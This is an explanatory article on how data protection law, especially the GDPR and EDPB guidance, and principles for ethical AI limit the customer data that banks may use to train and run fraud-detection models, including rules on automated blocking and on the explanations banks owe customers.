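# Data protection and ethical AI rules in bank fraud detection: what customer data banks may use

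## How banks use customer data to detect fraud, and what the rules ask

Fraud detection in banking means finding payments, logins and accounts that serve criminals, if possible before the money leaves. Banks long relied on fixed rules, such as an alert for any foreign card payment above a certain amount. Many now also use a fraud-detection model, a statistical or machine-learning system that scores a payment, login or account for the likelihood of fraud. These models learn from records of customers' payments, devices and behaviour. Privacy law applies to these records because they are personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable person). Consumer protection law and principles for ethical AI add further limits. Together, these rules and principles govern which data a bank may use, how long it may keep them, who it may share them with and what decisions it may base on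 them.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud figures from payment firms across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts the total for 2024 at €4.2 billion, 17% more than in 2023. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, which are payments from one account to another. In 74% of credit transfer fraud by value, the criminal had manipulated the payer into starting the transfer, which is usually called authorised push payment fraud. A strange device or location can expose a thief with a stolen password, but a deceived customer pays from their own phone, at home, with the right password. The bank then has to examine the recipient's account and the customer's own behaviour instead, which helps explain why banks want more data on both.

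### One payment, from collection to label

Suppose a customer opens a banking app at eleven at night and sends €900 to an account they have never paid before.

Banks start with the data they already hold and the data they can read from the customer's phone. In *Data Protection in the Digital Financial Landscape*, Giroud, a lawyer at Luxembourg's data-protection authority, lists payment data (amount, time, account number, recipient), purchase data (the goods, the date and place) and behavioural data such as location, device type and time spent browsing. Giroud counts the customer's fraud score as payment data, so the model's output is personal data too.

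A bank can also record how the customer types. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a design for password security, measures how long each key is held down and the time between keystrokes, because a changed rhythm may mean that another person or an automated tool is logging in. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) classes typing rhythm as a behavioural biometric. This matters because European law gives stricter protection to special-category data, such as data on health, religion, ethnicity or biometric identity. Ordinary payments, such as a monthly transfer to a trade union or the payment of a clinic's bill, can fall into the same category because of what they reveal.

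A bank usually knows much less about the recipient of a payment than about its own customer. In Brazil, the paying bank queries a central directory before it sends money through Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), the reply contains the receiving account's type and age, its number of recent payments, open fraud reports and any fraud markers from other institutions. The bank sees nothing else about the recipient at that moment. These fields help it spot mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money.

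Software then turns the records into features, the numbers the model compares. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-fraud model with 87 features, including the amount, the type of merchant, the distance from the cardholder's home region, whether the device matches the known one, and how spending over the past hour, day and week compares with the cardholder's habits. The model is a representative profile of a European retail bank, not a specific deployment. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a paper on finding mule accounts, uses 280 features, some of which compare the last 7 days with a 180-day baseline to show a sudden jump in activity. For the €900 payment, the features might record a new payee, a familiar phone and an amount six times the customer's usual transfer.

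The newest models depend much less on hand-built features. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, names Revolut, Visa, Nubank and Featurespace among the firms that have trained large models directly on transaction histories. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes Revolut's model, which was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, including movements within the app and communications as well as payments. A compliance officer can check why each of 87 named features is there. When a model is trained on whole histories, the officer can still list the kinds of field, about 60 in Revolut's case, but not the combinations of them that the model uses.

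The model returns a score, and the bank compares it with a threshold. Staff set the threshold in advance, during testing, as *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) describes, so the comparison adds almost no delay. A higher threshold lets more fraud through but produces fewer false positives, which are legitimate payments or customers that the model flags as fraudulent. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) argue that a bank should base its threshold on its review capacity and tolerance for risk.

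If the score exceeds the threshold, the bank can refuse the payment, hold it for an analyst or ask the customer to confirm it. How much a human can contribute depends on the time available. Mestre and colleagues describe a system that has 200 milliseconds for everything, including explaining the score. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a monitoring system built for the euro area's ten-second limit on instant payments. Brazil lets a bank hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which the payment settles by default if no analyst has resolved the alert. In simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of alerts under one fixed rule expired in this way. Matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrive cut the figure to 2% with the same total hours. Poor scheduling can therefore leave many alerts unreviewed even when a bank has a human review procedure.

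Blocking early matters because recovery seldom works. Brazil's official recovery scheme returned about 9% of the accepted contested value in 2025.

The bank later learns whether the payment was fraudulent from the customer's complaint or an analyst's finding, and adds this outcome, called the label, to the training data. *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (Jain, Kulkarni and Lin, 2025) describes a design that retrains the model on both analysts' corrections and confirmed labels. Zeimarani and colleagues point out that this process is flawed because nobody observes whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraud. If the customer does not complain about a wrongly blocked payment, the bank may record the block as a success, and the next version of the model will learn from the error.

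### What the false positives add up to

The following figures are invented for illustration. Of 1,000,000 payments, 500 are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments. In the second column, the law forbids the use of one data field and the catch rate falls to 70%. In the third, the original model is applied to payments where fraud is much rarer.

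| | Base case | Forbidden field | Rarer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds per million payments | 500 | 500 | 20 |
| Frauds caught | 400 | 350 | 16 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 150 | 4 |
| False positives | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Alerts that are true frauds | 7.4% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

A model that catches four in five frauds is still wrong in about 93% of its alerts, because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by about 2,000 to 1. Real fraud rates vary widely around this base case. The EBA and ECB found that, by number, 0.068% of remote card payments and 0.002% of credit transfers were fraudulent in 2024. The last column uses the credit transfer rate.

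The 0.5% is harder to check against practice, but its order of magnitude is realistic. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which reports on a card-payment model in production, compares systems at an intervention budget of 0.5%. The profile from Mestre and colleagues is far more favourable. Of its alerts, 71% are true frauds, which at its fraud rate of 0.08% implies that it wrongly flags fewer than 3 legitimate payments in 10,000, but that figure does not come from a real bank.

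Reviewing an alert also takes time, up to twenty minutes according to *ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on cheque fraud. At twenty minutes each, the roughly 5,400 alerts in the base case would take about 1,800 hours.

Without the forbidden field, the bank misses 50 more frauds per million payments. At the EBA and ECB's average values for 2024, these total about €3,800 if they are card frauds and about €108,000 if they are fraudulent credit transfers. The bank could lower its threshold to get back to 80%, but it would then flag more legitimate customers. A data restriction therefore harms fraud victims or wrongly flagged customers, and the bank has some choice about which. Comparing the two harms requires a monetary value for a wrong block, and there is little evidence to base one on. Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume a value of 50 reais plus 2% of the amount.

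A drop from 80% to 70% may understate the loss for some kinds of data. Ostroukhov and colleagues compared the smallest version of Revolut's model with a variant that had no profile data, such as the customer's plan, region, balance band and the dates of first events on the account. The version with profile data had 85.6% higher recall (the share of frauds caught) and 46.8% higher precision (the share of alerts that are true frauds). These are relative gains, and the paper gives no absolute figures. In the example, losing the profile data would cut the catch rate from 80% to about 43%. But the test removed a whole class of data from a small model, and a bank that could not use one field would look for substitutes.

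### Training the model and running it

To train a model, a bank assembles the histories of many customers, attaches the labels and adjusts the model until its scores separate fraud from the rest. Training doesn't stop anyone's payment, but when the bank runs the model on one customer's payment and recent history, the result may stop that customer from paying. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore advises organisations in many cases to treat development and deployment as separate purposes, possibly on different legal grounds. The ICO's *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI?* adds that the rules on automated decisions may apply only from deployment, and that data-protection law also covers people scored by a deployed model even if their data wasn't used to train it.

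Its reasoning on contracts shows why the distinction matters in practice. An organisation may process a customer's data where its contract with that customer requires it. A bank might argue that it must check a customer's payments to provide a safe account. That argument does not cover training, because one person's records make almost no difference to a model built from millions.

In fraud detection, training a model and using it are not cleanly separate, since a payment scored today becomes a training example once it is labelled. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says the distinction should be assessed case by case. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) also states that a finished model is not always free of personal data. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data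 from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If it is not anonymous, unlawful training can affect whether later use is lawful. A bank that takes a model from another company should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully.

Claims that data are anonymous need careful checking for the same reason. In pseudonymised data, a bank has replaced direct identifiers with codes that someone can still link back to a person. Such data are still personal data when the bank holds them. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe Revolut's event histories as pseudonymised in one passage and the data as fully anonymised in another. European data protection rules cover pseudonymised data but not anonymised data, so whether they apply here depends on which description is correct.

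The EU may soon legislate for both phases. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a reform package. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would allow organisations to rely on legitimate interest, a ground that needs no consent, to develop and operate AI. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

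### Fraud detection and anti-money-laundering checks

Banks check payments for signs of fraud or money laundering, before or after executing them, and call this transaction monitoring. Fraud detection is meant to stop money from leaving a victim's account, while anti-money-laundering checks are meant to find people who are hiding the criminal origin of money. The law requires banks to carry out anti-money-laundering checks and report suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit. A fraud victim wants to hear from the bank at once, but a bank that reports a suspected launderer generally may not tell that customer about the report.

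Sources disagree on whether money laundering detection needs to be as fast as fraud detection. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) argues that real-time detection is unnecessary for laundering because authorities expect a person to validate each alert, heavy automation can increase the risk of fines, and reporting deadlines are long (60 days in one example). *KONTOGRAPH* disagrees, arguing that instant payments have removed both the overnight window for analysis and the delay in which a bank could recall funds. Both can be right, since a bank may have weeks to file a report but must act immediately to stop the money. Speed matters most with mule accounts, where the proceeds of a fraud committed minutes earlier are already being laundered.

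Because of this separation, a bank that holds customer data to comply with anti-money-laundering law is not automatically permitted to use them in a fraud-detection model. That law requires the bank to hold identity documents and information on the source of a customer's wealth, and Giroud stresses that the bank must be able to show that these data are adequate and relevant for that purpose.

### The common rules and where they apply

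Data-protection laws differ between countries, but most build on similar rules. These rules apply mainly to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data (a "data fiduciary" in Indian law). In bank fraud detection, the controller is normally the bank.

| Rule | What the bank must do | Stage of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Have a ground in law for each use of personal data | Every stage, with training and running considered separately |
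| Purpose limitation | Avoid using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one | Collection, and any reuse of data, labels or model |
| Data minimisation | Process only data necessary for the purpose | Choice of data and features |
| Retention limits | Delete data once the purpose no longer requires them | Payment histories, training sets, labels, fraud markers |
| Transparency | Tell customers which data it uses and why | Collection, and again after a block |
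| Limits on automated decisions | Restrict decisions without meaningful human involvement, and offer safeguards | Threshold, block and review |
| Accountability | Comply, and be able to prove it | Every stage |

The possible legal bases for processing customer data include consent, a contract, a legal duty and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a bank to process data without consent when a real interest makes it necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. Consent suits fraud detection badly because customers must be able to withdraw it, and criminals would do so to avoid detection.

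Purpose limitation is harder to satisfy when a bank uses one large model for several tasks. Macmillan (2019), in *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report for the UN's telecommunications agency, observes that firms struggle to announce a purpose when machine learning may reveal it only later. A bank that uses data only to detect fraud avoids this problem because it knows its purpose from the start. But Revolut uses the same model for fraud detection, credit scoring and product recommendations. A customer who expects the bank to check for fraud may not expect the same record of app use to help decide on a loan.

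Macmillan sees a direct conflict between data minimisation and an industry that collects as much data as it can. The ICO offers a workable test, under which data are not necessary merely because they might be useful. A bank can produce better evidence of necessity by training the model with and without a given type of data, as Revolut did with profile data. The results do not always favour more processing. When the same researchers added a more powerful tool for reading free text, such as payment descriptions, precision on fraud rose by 3.8% and recall fell by 0.7%, again in relative terms. Free text can also contain the name of a customer's union or clinic.

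Engineering needs also affect how much past data banks use. Revolut's researchers used 25 months of data, in part because older events may reflect habits and products that no longer matter. A model may need only recent history, but its effect on a person can last much longer. Zeimarani and colleagues note that in Brazil a fraud marker stays in the directory for five years. Since September 2026, the person concerned can contest the marker and must receive a decision within seven days.

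A solely automated decision is one made about a person without meaningful human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in limited situations, and gives people the right to contest them and obtain human intervention. When a block takes 200 milliseconds, nobody has time to act first, so any human involvement has to come afterwards. Transparency also conflicts with security, because customers can hardly contest a block without knowing the reason, but fraudsters can use a detailed reason to work out what to change.

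To be accountable, a bank must keep a written record of these choices. European law also requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses. This is a written analysis, done before the processing starts, of the risks to people and the safeguards against them. The bank would use it to record why it chose its threshold and how many customers it expects to flag wrongly.

### Principles for ethical AI

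Alongside these laws, regulators, industry bodies and banks have adopted principles for ethical AI, and four recur. Fairness means a model should not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage, and a bank can measure this in several ways. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* applies fairness to the whole life of a system, from how staff formulate the problem to when they switch the system off. Explainability means the people affected and the people in charge can understand why a model gave its result. Jain and colleagues give the example of a message telling a customer that the bank stopped a payment because it came from an unusual device, and would have approved it from the registered phone. Human oversight means someone with the time and authority to overrule the model checks its work. Accountability means a named person or body answers for the outcome.

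A binding rule states what an organisation must do, and a regulator or court can impose a fine or an order if it fails. A principle sets a direction, leaves the bank to work out the details, and usually carries no penalty of its own. Fairness and accountability are both legal duties under the GDPR and headings in voluntary codes. Macmillan thinks ethical codes become more important where machine learning strains the law. In the worked example, the law may entitle each of the 5,000 wrongly flagged customers to challenge the decision. The bank's own commitment to fairness may be the only reason it examines whether those customers come disproportionately from one neighbourhood or one immigrant community.

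## The GDPR and a bank's own fraud model

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, mentions bank fraud by name only in two recitals. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation's articles, but they don't grant permission to use data. A bank that trains a fraud-detection model on its own customers' payments must therefore justify both the training and the later use of the model under the GDPR's general rules.

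### Four possible legal bases

Article 6 lists six legal bases, and a bank can plausibly argue for four of them: consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interest.

Consent is the weakest legal basis for training a fraud model, partly because customers can withdraw it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020) also explain that accepting general terms and conditions does not count as consent. The directive, an EU payments law known as PSD2, requires "explicit consent" from people who use payment services, but the EDPB reads this as agreement to a contract term, which is not consent under the GDPR. A box that a customer ticks when opening an account therefore gives the bank no legal basis for training a model. The bank also can't rely on consent from the person at the other end of the payment, because it would have to process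 that person's data before it could ask.

Banks mainly rely on contract as their legal basis for carrying out payments. To rely on it for fraud detection too, a bank would have to show that it cannot perform the main object of the contract without the processing, and the EDPB adds that processing can be useful without being necessary. A bank can send €900 to a new payee without scoring the transfer for fraud, although it can reasonably argue that customers also pay for a safe account. As the ICO's reasoning showed, that argument does not extend to training the model.

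A legal obligation looks more promising, and banks prefer it. The European Banking Federation argues in its *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation* (2024) that banks have to prevent fraud and can face sanctions if they neglect it. It points to the planned Payment Services Regulation, which contains an explicit duty to monitor transactions and a list of data for doing so. Găbudeanu, Brici and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Intrusiveness in Financial-Banking Fraud Detection*, also treat legal obligation as the usual basis, but they see a weakness in it. Payments law requires banks to detect fraud but doesn't specify how, so a bank that processes more data than the duty requires may have no legal basis for the excess.

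The European Banking Federation fears that banks could be left without either legal basis. A regulator might find a duty too vague to count as a legal obligation, and then reject legitimate interest because the bank was acting under a duty. The federation asked the EDPB for criteria to decide which basis applies. Until there are clear criteria, banks are probably safest relying on legal obligation for the monitoring that payments law clearly requires, and on legitimate interest for training the model and for anything beyond that minimum.

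The choice of legal basis also affects customers' right to object. Under Article 21, a customer can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the bank must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the customer's interests. Customers do not have this right when the bank processes their data to meet a legal obligation.

### The legitimate-interest test

A bank that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions: it must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the customer's interests and rights must not override it. Recital 47 says that processing "strictly necessary" to prevent fraud is a legitimate interest. The EDPB says more cautiously that it "could" be one, and expects a careful evaluation of each case. The recital helps with the first condition, but the bank must still prove the other two.

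In 2024 the EDPB published draft guidelines on legitimate interest for consultation. As the European Banking Federation quotes them, a bank should specify which type of fraud it wants to prevent, and that fraud should be "of substantial importance". The federation replies that hardly any fraud would fail this requirement. That is fair for payment fraud, given the size of the losses. Naming the type of fraud is still useful because it determines which data the bank can justify using. For example, a bank can more easily justify analysing typing rhythm to detect the use of stolen passwords than to detect authorised push payment fraud, where the real customer is typing.

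**Necessity.** The bank must ask whether it could achieve the same result by less intrusive means. The federation wants the standard softened to what is "reasonably" necessary, and warns that the strict version could slow innovation. Găbudeanu and colleagues reviewed the fraud-detection methods that researchers had proposed since 2018 and graded the data by intrusiveness:

| Data | Assessment by Găbudeanu and colleagues |
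|---|---|
| Fixed rules written by fraud staff | Generally not intrusive |
| Transaction details | Generally acceptable, but intrusive where they expose private life, as with merchant codes for health care or daily shopping patterns |
| Recipient's details | Useful for matching against known fraudsters, but intrusive if the bank profiles people who are not its customers |
| Device | Acceptable for general details such as phone model and browser version, but not for installed apps, personal settings or continuous location |
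| Customer's behaviour when using the bank's services | Can be very intrusive and lead to wrong inferences |
| Other information the bank already holds about the customer | Most probably intrusive |

The last row conflicts with the evidence from Revolut, whose model caught far more fraud with profile data, most of which belong in that row. A bank with such a result has a good argument that the data are necessary, even if they look intrusive. The argument would be stronger if the bank had also tested each field separately, since some may add nothing.

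**Balancing.** The bank then weighs its interest against the effects on customers. Under the draft guidelines, the bank should consider the nature of the data, the context, the consequences of the processing and what people can reasonably expect. The European Banking Federation complains that the guidelines list these factors without explaining how to weigh them. For instance, no guideline specifies whether catching the 400 frauds in the worked example justifies about 5,000 false positives. The answer depends heavily on what happens after a customer is flagged, because a flag that the customer can clear in a minute does far less harm than one that freezes an account for a week.

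A bank can improve the balance by adding safeguards, such as faster release of wrongly blocked payments. According to the federation's account of the draft, measures that the GDPR already requires do not count, and a bank that adds other safeguards must repeat the balancing. The federation thinks both rules go too far.

Payment recipients can be what the EDPB calls "silent parties", people whose data a payment firm handles without having a contract with them. They may not know that the firm holds their data. A bank can defend checking one recipient's account for signs of a money mule as part of protecting its customer, but a permanent file on everyone its customers have ever paid is much harder to defend.

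### What customers expected in 2021

Reasonable expectations matter in the balancing, but there is little evidence about what bank customers expect. In March and April 2021, Găbudeanu and colleagues distributed an online questionnaire in Romania by e-mail and on social networks and received 425 valid responses. Respondents answered most questions with a score from 1 to 5.

Respondents were close to neutral on privacy. Their average scores were between 3.08 and 3.31 for the intrusiveness of data collection and analysis, and 3.73 for the usefulness of AI analysis by banks. They hardly distinguished between kinds of data. Information the bank held for other reasons, which lawyers would usually consider intrusive, scored much like payment data.

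Respondents had far stronger views on blocking. Blocking a suspicious payment and then asking the customer to confirm it scored 4.52, and almost 70% of respondents gave it the top mark, although the researchers had assumed that people would dislike automatic blocks. A similar share strongly rejected letting the payment through and notifying the customer at the end of the day. Asked who was responsible for detecting fraud, 86.5% gave their own bank the highest score.

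The sample limits what a bank can conclude from this survey. Respondents were highly educated: fewer than 7% had only a high school degree. Economists were the largest professional group, and only about 13% of respondents were over 50. People who answer online questionnaires are also likely to be comfortable with digital banking. The survey is five years old and had no questions about models that learn from a customer's whole history.

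Even a better survey would not settle the legal question. The EDPB's draft guidelines say that customers do not necessarily expect a practice because it is common in an industry or mentioned in a privacy notice. The European Banking Federation objects that such notices exist to shape expectations. Both positions have some merit, but a notice that few customers read is weak evidence of what they expect.

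### The dispute over guidance on AI training

The banks' main complaint was that the EDPB's draft guidelines gave no example involving AI. The European Banking Federation argued in November 2024 that banks must be able to train and test fraud models on personal data, because they cannot guarantee the accuracy of an untested model. It asked the EDPB to say explicitly that legitimate interest covers this. It also wanted banks to be allowed to assess similar kinds of processing in a single balancing exercise.

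The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models followed about four weeks later and met part of the request. Under the opinion, legitimate interest can support both developing and using an AI model if the three conditions are met. Its examples of interests that may be legitimate include developing a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour.

That example settles only the first condition, which was never the difficult one for banks. The opinion expressly leaves out four issues that a bank's fraud model raises: special-category data, automated decisions, the compatibility of new purposes with old ones, and data protection impact assessments. The federation's complaint about missing examples therefore remains largely justified. Its broader demand for certainty is harder to meet, because two banks can use the same kind of model with very different data and error rates, and one may pass the test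 while the other fails.

### Reusing old payments and deciding how long to keep them

A bank may want to train its model on three-year-old payment data that it collected to carry out the payments. Under Article 6(4), it may use the data for a new purpose if the customer consents, if a suitable law provides for it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the bank considers the link between the purposes, its relationship with the customer, the nature of the data, the consequences for the customer and the safeguards.

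Most of these points favour fraud detection. It protects the payments for which the bank collected the data, and the customer already deals with the bank. This reasoning does not extend to using the data for marketing. Găbudeanu and colleagues argue that a bank should not use a profile built for fraud prevention to refuse someone financial services.

A stricter rule applies when a bank's app shows customers their accounts at other banks, as many apps do. The bank is then acting as an account information provider, and PSD2 forbids such providers from using the data for anything but the service the customer requested. The EDPB concludes that a bank cannot justify another use by arguing that it is compatible with the original purpose, which leaves only consent or a specific law. A bank should therefore separate these records from its own payment histories before it assembles a training set.

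The GDPR does not specify how many years a bank may keep personal data, but the bank must tell customers how long it will keep their data or what criteria it uses to decide. Anti-money-laundering law can require the bank to keep some of the same records for longer, but that duty does not allow the bank to train its fraud model on them for longer.

Găbudeanu and colleagues admit that a limit is hard to set for a model that keeps learning. They suggest, among other things, training it only on confirmed frauds and then having it look for abnormal behaviour. This would reduce the data considerably, but most fraud models also need legitimate payments for comparison. A bank could keep a sample of those. It could also train the model on 12, 24 and 36 months of history and compare the results. If the third year barely improves the results, the bank has no good reason to keep it for training.

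Deleting old records does not remove what a model has learned from them. Regular retraining on current records reduces this problem if the bank also retires old versions of the model.

### Payments that reveal health, religion or union membership

Article 9 prohibits the processing of special-category data unless an exception applies. Even a single payment can reveal such data, and the EDPB's examples include union fees, medical bills, and donations to churches and political parties. A series of payments can also reveal something that no single payment does, and the EDPB thinks there is a considerable chance that a firm handling transaction data also processes special-category data.

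Neither legitimate interest nor contract is among the exceptions in Article 9, so a bank can pass the legitimate-interest test and still breach the article. The EDPB considers only two exceptions realistic for payment services: explicit consent and substantial public interest. Explicit consent fails for the reasons already given. Substantial public interest requires an EU or national law that addresses special-category data, is proportionate and contains specific safeguards, so a general wish to reduce fraud is not enough.

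Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, which rely on the Court of Justice, payment data is sensitive if someone could objectively infer a sensitive fact from it, such as a customer's religion from payments to a church. This applies even if the bank has no interest in the customer's religion and sees the church only as a payee. The European Banking Federation calls this reading too broad. It would cover nearly every payment history in Europe, which gives legislators a practical reason to provide a clear exception but doesn't justify banks in assuming that one already exists.

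Where no exception applies, the EDPB recommends technical measures to keep the data out. Before training, a bank could replace the names of clinics, churches and unions with a neutral code and drop the free-text description of each payment. Revolut's mixed results with free text suggest that some banks would lose little by dropping it. But masking is never complete, since a fixed amount paid on the same day each month may still look like a union fee.

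### When a blocked payment is an automated decision

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU treated the article as a prohibition in its leading judgment on the subject, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so a bank can break it even if no customer complains.

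The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what it knew about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that a score is itself a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Otherwise the customer would have had no remedy, since the agency claimed not to decide and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

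If a bank both scores the €900 payment and blocks it, the roles are not divided as they were in SCHUFA, and the block is plainly a decision. If software applies the threshold and nobody looks at the payment, the decision is also solely automated. It is less certain whether the effect is significant enough. Găbudeanu and colleagues think that even a temporary block has a legal effect. A bank could reply that an hour's delay is hardly comparable to the refusal of a loan. The court has not ruled on payments, and the answer may depend on whether the money was a gift to a friend or the deposit on a flat. Since the bank cannot know this in advance, it would be prudent to treat every block as covered.

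SCHUFA applies more directly when a bank buys fraud scores from another company. If the bank follows those scores almost every time, the seller also makes decisions under Article 22 and needs its own exception.

Closing an account is a clearer case because it ends a contract, and the judgment expressly covers scores that lead a company to establish, implement or terminate one. The bank also has time to involve an employee. But an employee's sign-off may not be enough, because the reasoning about a lender that follows a score almost every time also applies to an analyst who does so. Most alerts are false positives, so an analyst who upholds nearly all of them is probably not checking them properly. Banks can measure how often analysts uphold alerts, and a regulator could ask for the figures.

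### The exceptions for fraud

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Recital 71 names fraud monitoring and prevention as something such a law may authorise, but the recital is not itself an exemption, so a bank relying on the second ground still needs an actual law. The Court of Justice held that a national law of this kind must respect the GDPR's basic principles and cannot fix the outcome of the legitimate-interest balancing in advance.

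Without such a law, a bank will usually have to rely on its contract with the customer. For an instant payment, it can argue that no employee could act within ten seconds, so an automatic hold is necessary to offer the service safely. That argument does not justify an automatic final refusal, which an analyst could decide an hour later, and it justifies automatically closing an account even less. A sensible design therefore lets the model pause a payment but leaves final refusals and account closures to people.

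When a bank relies on contract or consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A message asking the customer to confirm the payment satisfies part of this, and it matches what the survey respondents wanted. Such a message works badly against authorised push payment fraud, because a deceived customer will confirm. In those cases the bank needs an employee who can talk to the customer and is prepared to disagree with them.

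Under Recital 71, the automated decisions covered by Article 22 should not concern children, which matters to banks that offer accounts to teenagers. Article 22 also bars basing these decisions on special-category data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest applies. A bank can check whether a model with named features uses such data, but it can hardly do so for one trained on whole payment histories.

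### What explanation the bank owes

If a bank blocks a customer's payment by a solely automated decision, the customer can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her credit came out too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit was good.

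An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

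For the €900 payment, a bank might explain that it compared the transfer with the customer's habits and that the new payee and unusual amount raised the score. It could add that the payment would have gone through if the customer had paid this person before. For a closed account, the bank would have to describe the pattern it found, not just cite "unusual activity". For example, it could say that the account received money from eleven strangers in two days and passed it on within minutes. The customer could then show that they had been collecting money for a group holiday.

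The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy with the newest models. Banks often explain a complex model with a second, simpler method that estimates which features mattered. If the estimate is wrong, the customer gets a clear but false explanation, which is close to what went wrong in Vienna. A bank should therefore test its explanations as well as its model, for instance by changing the feature said to be decisive and checking whether the score falls.

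### What the bank may withhold

Fraudsters can also be customers and send the same requests. The European Banking Federation warns that too much public information in privacy notices would teach them to get around the controls. The EDPB's draft guidelines say that a general reference to "combating fraud" in these notices is not enough. Anyone can read a notice, so a bank has good reason to limit it to the types of fraud, the categories of data and the possible consequences. The answer to a customer's request concerns one person's data and can contain more detail.

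A bank cannot simply declare its rules secret. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that refuses an explanation because it would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer receives. The ruling also overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. A bank's thresholds and weights may well qualify as trade secrets, since their secrecy makes them valuable. Article 23 of the GDPR also lets legislators restrict the right of access by law in order to prevent crime, but a bank cannot restrict it through internal policy.

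A bank can probably withhold exact thresholds, the weight of each feature and details of other customers, as long as the remaining explanation still makes sense. The court's suggestion of telling people what would have changed the result is the hardest part to apply. Telling a customer that a payment under €500 would have gone through is clear and accurate, but also very useful to a thief. Saying that the payment would have gone through from the customer's registered phone is much safer, because a thief usually does not have the phone. The GDPR does not prescribe which comparison to use, so banks have some room to choose those that criminals cannot exploit.

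The right to an explanation of the model's logic depends on whether Article 22 applies. If an employee made a real decision, the customer can still obtain their personal data but has a weaker claim to that explanation. Banks therefore have an incentive to describe their reviews as human, which gives regulators a reason to examine how those reviews work.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, describes a new Article 88c under which organisations could rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. The Commission also wanted to reword Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. For banks, this would matter more for account closures than for instant payments, where no human has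 time to act.

The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 88c would tie large-scale model development to legitimate interest. Member states also had doubts. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April 2026 note, explains why the second compromise text dropped the article. Regulators had already confirmed that AI developers could use legitimate interest, so the article added no certainty. It would also have put a technology-specific rule into a law meant to be technology-neutral, and it seemed to favour one legal basis over the others. The compromise text kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions and moved the clarification about contracts to a recital.

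After Article 88c was deleted, the Council restored an article on legitimate interest for AI in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes this position as releasing personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Parliament still has to settle its position and then negotiate a final text with the Council.

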